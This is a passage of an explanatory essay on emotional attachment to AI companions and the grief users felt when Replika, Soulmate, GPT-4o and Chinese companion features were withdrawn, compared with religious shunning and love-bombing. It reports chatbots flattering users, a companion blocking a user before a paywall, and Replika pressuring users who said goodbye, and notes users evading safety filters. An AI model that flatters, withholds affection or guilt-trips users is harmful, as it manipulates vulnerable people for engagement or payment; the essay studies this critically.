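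### What a motive could change for the user

Participants in Fogg and Nass's study enjoyed praise from a computer even though they knew it had no basis for its compliments. A chatbot's flattery may therefore please users even if it comes only from a learned tendency, and attachment can begin without a strategy behind it.

A strategy can still matter because it changes what the person receives. A group's leaders can have a dozen members praise the same guest, concentrate on promising recruits, and withhold affection until someone complies. Training on immediate approval does little to encourage a model to withhold praise, because doing so would probably lower the rating of that response, even if it made later praise more welcome. This may be why ordinary assistants are steadily agreeable instead of alternating between warm and cold.

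A company's commercial interest can affect users' attachment to a chatbot through what the company chooses to measure. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If a company measured this by asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped, training might reduce flattery. If it counted return visits instead, training could favour anything that brought people back, including quarrels followed by reconciliations, and the result could look like a strategy even if nobody had planned it.

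Users' beliefs about the motive may also matter, since people have more reason to distrust praise from someone who profits from it, but that distrust depends on what they know. The woman whose companion blocked her could see that their arguments led to a paywall. She could not tell whether a designer had written the blocking into the app or the model had learned it from stories about jealous boyfriends, and she had to win the companion back in either case.

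## What happens when the affection stops

A chatbot's affection can end abruptly, because the company that runs it can change the model, remove a feature or close the app. Companies have done this several times since 2020, usually to every user at once. These events are natural experiments, in which researchers study the effects of a change made for other reasons. If users grieve, they had probably formed a bond while the affection was steady.

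### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped flirting with its users. Italy's data protection authority had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka, the app's developer, responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had welcomed their users' advances now replied, "let's change the subject." One user, quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025), compared the change to being in love when "your partner got a damn lobotomy". On Reddit, people described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

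In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) used software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 0.10% | 3.30% |

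The share of negative posts did not rise like this over the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or the mere fact of an update probably doesn't explain the rise. Many of the apparently joyful posts were ironic or nostalgic, or described ways around the filter. Of the 100 posts the researchers read that the software had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and in 40 the users linked it to having lost their Replika altogether.

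Posts mentioning mental health became five times as common, rising from 4 to 63, but were still rare. Mentions of refunds outnumbered them by about five to one, so many people were reacting as customers as well as partners. Some were also mourning the loss of sexual content, which is not the same as affection.

To test coldness separately, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that it had made their companion cold and uninterested in deep conversation, and others that their companion had not changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated their expected mourning at 51, and the second at 8. When the company also offered a way back to the original companion, the first group's rating fell to 39. These are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would feel about a real loss.

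A survey of 120 Replika users by the same team helps to separate grief from ordinary disappointment. They expected to be about as disappointed at losing their Replika as at losing their favourite app, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. The average mourning score was 64 out of 100 for a Replika, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

Users can also mourn a companion that is still warm but has lost its memory of them. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) reports that the Replika community grieved after an update in December 2020 wiped users' shared history with their companions. In Kirk's trial, by contrast, an AI's memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference to attachment. But that trial lasted four weeks, and some Replika users had built up their history over years.

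The closure of Soulmate, another companion app, later in 2023 is a clearer example of affection that stayed constant until it ended. Users had a few days' notice, according to Scientific American, so they could say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, obtained ethics approval within about a day and asked 58 users open-ended questions. Most described a complex experience that resembled a death, either metaphorically or literally. Many prepared for the end with their companions, and most saved the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another service.

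The companions had not rejected anyone, so the grief can't have been a reaction to rejection. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who felt little had less reason to answer it. Syracuse University reports that even among those who did answer, a few were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back within days for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model, and it did so on 13 February, with limited exceptions. GPT-4o had received the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it had also been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so many people knew it well.

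The protesters gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 59% fitted none of the categories.

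Some of the attached users had named their chatbot and did not believe another model could be the same individual. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye" to Hugh, a "best AI friend". A third said using a new model was like meeting a new person.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest for longer, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified them. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship (15% of all classified posts), 31% cited the model's conversational style, and 29% cited users' rights. A post could have two reasons.

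Wu's figures are provisional. A human researcher coded the reasons in 200 of the posts, and for several categories those codes agreed only moderately with the majority of five language models. Checks on other parts of the coding were unfinished. The two studies' percentages also measure somewhat different things, since a post can express affection without giving it as a reason to keep the model.

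Neither study can show how common such attachment is among ChatGPT users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and Wu's came from 6,270. In a service with 100 million users, 6,270 people would be about 6 per 100,000. The share who were attached could be much higher, because many people who miss a chatbot would never say so in public. It could also be lower, because some protesters had no bond with the model and were angry about losing a work tool. People who didn't notice the change had no reason to use the hashtag. To estimate the share, researchers would have needed to survey a random sample of users before and after the removal.

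Lai acknowledges that posts written for an audience may also exaggerate grief. People campaigning to bring the model back have an incentive to exaggerate, because a moving story may help them succeed.

The protest was partly about having no choice. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief. People's anger at OpenAI is therefore a poor measure of their attachment to GPT-4o.

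Users who were attached to their chatbot seemed to take its loss harder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about Replika's 2023 change and OpenAI's move to GPT-5. The Replika posts were sadder and more often mentioned the total loss of the companion, which may be because people choose Replika for company, while many ChatGPT users come for other reasons. After both changes, however, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and of longing for the old version.

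In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. They found that many of the relationships had begun by accident, while someone was using a chatbot for a practical purpose. Coping with model updates and loss was one of the community's six main topics.

### Whether the newer models were colder

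Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. Each model went through each conversation five times, and an automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
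|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the older and newer models, but the newer ones were better at recognising crises and slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In one conversation in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-recognition score fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A model that people love may therefore be less likely to detect when they are in danger.

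This is evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but it does not prove that users imagined the change. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which may have hidden differences in how warm each one is by default. All three averages were near the top of the scale, which left little room to tell good models apart. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and the people who protested may have been comparing GPT-4o with the full-sized model. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores.

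The test also did not score flattery. OpenAI could have made a model less flattering without making it less empathetic, and a user who had enjoyed the flattery might well have called the result cold. Familiarity could matter too. Users may miss a model they knew even if its replacement is just as kind, and a scripted ten-turn conversation with no shared past cannot measure that.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent than GPT-5-mini and that users remembered its best moments. If so, its warmth was less constant than it seemed, and theories of intermittent reward could more easily explain users' grief. But the idea is speculative. The spread of GPT-4o's empathy scores was only slightly wider than GPT-5-mini's and narrower than that of o4-mini, which inspired no comparable protest.

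### Endings that users choose

People also end these relationships themselves. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, searched five Reddit communities for posts about endings of every kind and coded about 800 by hand. People who chose to leave were more likely to move on, asked for less help and wrote about the relationship as finished. One had realised, with a companion's support, that they were transgender, and left to live more fully offline. Another gave up a chatbot by following strict rules, including no "one last message".

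After a company changed the companion, people often tried repeatedly to repair it. They loaded old conversations into new models or looked for ways around safety filters. One described the result as a "cyclical sequence of pain", in which the companion came back, went wrong and died again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues attribute these cycles to uncertainty. When a companion sounds different after an update, its user may not know whether the old one still exists, whereas someone who deletes an app knows what happened and who decided it.

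The finding that chosen endings bring more closure is plausible, but the choice may not cause the closure. People who decide to leave may already be less attached, or have more friends to turn to. People also post for different reasons. Someone whose chatbot has changed may be asking for a fix, while someone who has left may be writing a farewell. The same doubt applies to the finding that deprogrammed members of new religious movements condemned their old group more than those who left on their own. A chosen ending can still hurt. A married man who uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time in its fantasy world wrote that he felt empty and broken.

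Users can lose a chatbot companion through a decision that is not theirs and only partly the company's. In China, rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned AI services that "induce emotional dependence". According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), the chatbots Doubao and Qwen ended their custom companions that day. One woman had modelled a companion on her former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She moved her data to another app and paid to recreate the companion on a third, but it never felt the same.

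Yan, a Doubao user interviewed for The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* (2026), said the shutdown notice was like being told the date of a lover's death. Fu (2026), in *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, spoke to Li Linlin, who cried for days and compared the shutdown to parents separating a couple. Journalists look for striking cases, so these interviews show how deep the attachment can be, but not how common such deep attachment is. The rules may have been meant to prevent dependence, but they also caused people who were already dependent to lose their companions all at once.

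### Shunning and the way back

Some religious groups withdraw affection as a punishment. Among Jehovah's Witnesses, elders can remove a baptised member who commits what the religion considers a serious sin and does not repent. Other members then largely avoid that person, and the religion expects relatives who live elsewhere to minimise contact. Members treat someone who formally resigns in much the same way. The elders can readmit anyone they judge to have repented, and friends and family may then resume normal contact.

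Shunning is a much stronger form of the contingent affection at the Unification Church's workshops, where hosts looked sad if a guest disagreed. A shunned person knows what would bring the affection back, which gives them a reason to obey even after leaving. Members who have seen someone shunned also have a reason to obey. As the table shows, the companies that withdrew chatbots' affection did not ask users to behave differently to get it back.

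| Event | What people lost | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play and, for many, the companion's personality | From 24 March, choosing the old version, for those who had joined before February |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole app | Recreating the companion on another service |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model | Paying for ChatGPT, once OpenAI had restored the model |
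| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model | Nothing, for ordinary ChatGPT users |
| Doubao, July 2026 | Custom companions | Moving them to a sister app by 15 October |
| Shunning by Jehovah's Witnesses | Contact with friends and many relatives | Repenting to the elders' satisfaction |

In two of these cases, Replika and the first removal of GPT-4o, the company gave way. Users learned that they could recover a chatbot's affection by protesting together, whereas a shunned member recovers the group's affection by submitting alone. Only paying subscribers got GPT-4o back, but they did not have to change their beliefs or conduct.

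Individual users may still have felt that the chatbot was reacting to them. Replika's companions changed the subject when someone made an advance, so a rule that applied to everyone felt like a personal rejection. From September 2025, according to Wu, ChatGPT could also switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. One user complained on Reddit that trying to discuss "important stuff" with a companion kept triggering a switch to the safety model. In these cases, the familiar warmth depended on what the user said, which qualifies the claim that ordinary chatbots never withdraw it. A user could learn to avoid certain subjects, although nobody seems to have designed the switch to teach obedience.

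Who gets the blame also differs. A group that shuns people tells them that they brought it on themselves, while GPT-4o's users mostly blamed OpenAI. Of the #keep4o posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked it to keep or restore the model. Some users said that their companion was still there but trapped or possessed, so they could go on loving it while being furious with the company. This is harder for a shunned person, whose friends and parents are themselves refusing to speak. But some Replika users felt betrayed by both the companion and the company.

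Shunning among Jehovah's Witnesses is weak evidence about love-bombing. Many Witnesses grew up in the religion, so they lose parents and childhood friends who never had to recruit them. Someone who joined the Unification Church after an affectionate weekend and left two years later would be a closer match for a chatbot user. Barker counted how many members left, but her figures don't measure how much they missed the people they had met.

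A shunned person also usually loses much more. Soulmate's users could copy a companion's persona to another app, but a shunned person can't recreate a mother elsewhere. If former Witnesses grieved more than former chatbot users, the reason could be how many relationships they lost, how long those relationships had lasted, or that the people they lost are still alive and refusing contact. The comparison therefore would not show that contingent affection creates a stronger bond than constant affection does.

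### What the grief implies for theories of attachment

The grief at Soulmate's closure and the separation distress in Kirk's trial both count against a strict reading of traumatic bonding theory, under which kindness alone should not create a strong bond. At least some people can become attached enough to a chatbot to mourn it, even if it didn't punish them first.

A weaker version of the theory, that harshness strengthens a bond warmth has already created, could still be true. None of these events tests it, because researchers did not record how each companion had treated its user beforehand. Some companions had probably not always been kind. In the audit of companion apps, Replika sometimes answered a goodbye with emotional pressure, which may have made some users feel guilty or anxious.

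The first removal of GPT-4o is better evidence than the second. Before August 2025, most users who loved the model had fairly steady access to it. By February 2026, they had lost it once, regained it and then seen other models interrupt their more emotional conversations. This resembles intermittent reinforcement, though nobody planned it. Posting under #keep4o peaked around the final retirement, but the movement had also had six months to organise, so the increase can't show that uncertainty deepened anyone's attachment.

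Repeated attempts at repair could have a similar effect. A user who loads old conversations into a new model may occasionally hear the familiar voice, just often enough to keep trying. If so, a bond that began with constant affection could become harder to give up once the affection ended, because the user now recovers it only some of the time. Soulmate's users knew that the app was closing for good, so they would have had less reason to keep trying, but many could rebuild their companions elsewhere.

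Knowing how long the distress lasts would help distinguish the theories, but these studies can't measure it well. If the reward was constant, the distress should be sharp but fade fairly soon. Negative posts about Replika stayed unusually common for nearly a month, but the data ended in February, before Luka restored the old version. Posts under #keep4o continued after the final retirement, but by then different people may have been writing them. Researchers would need to ask the same users, including those who had never complained, how much they missed the chatbot a week, a month and a year after losing it.
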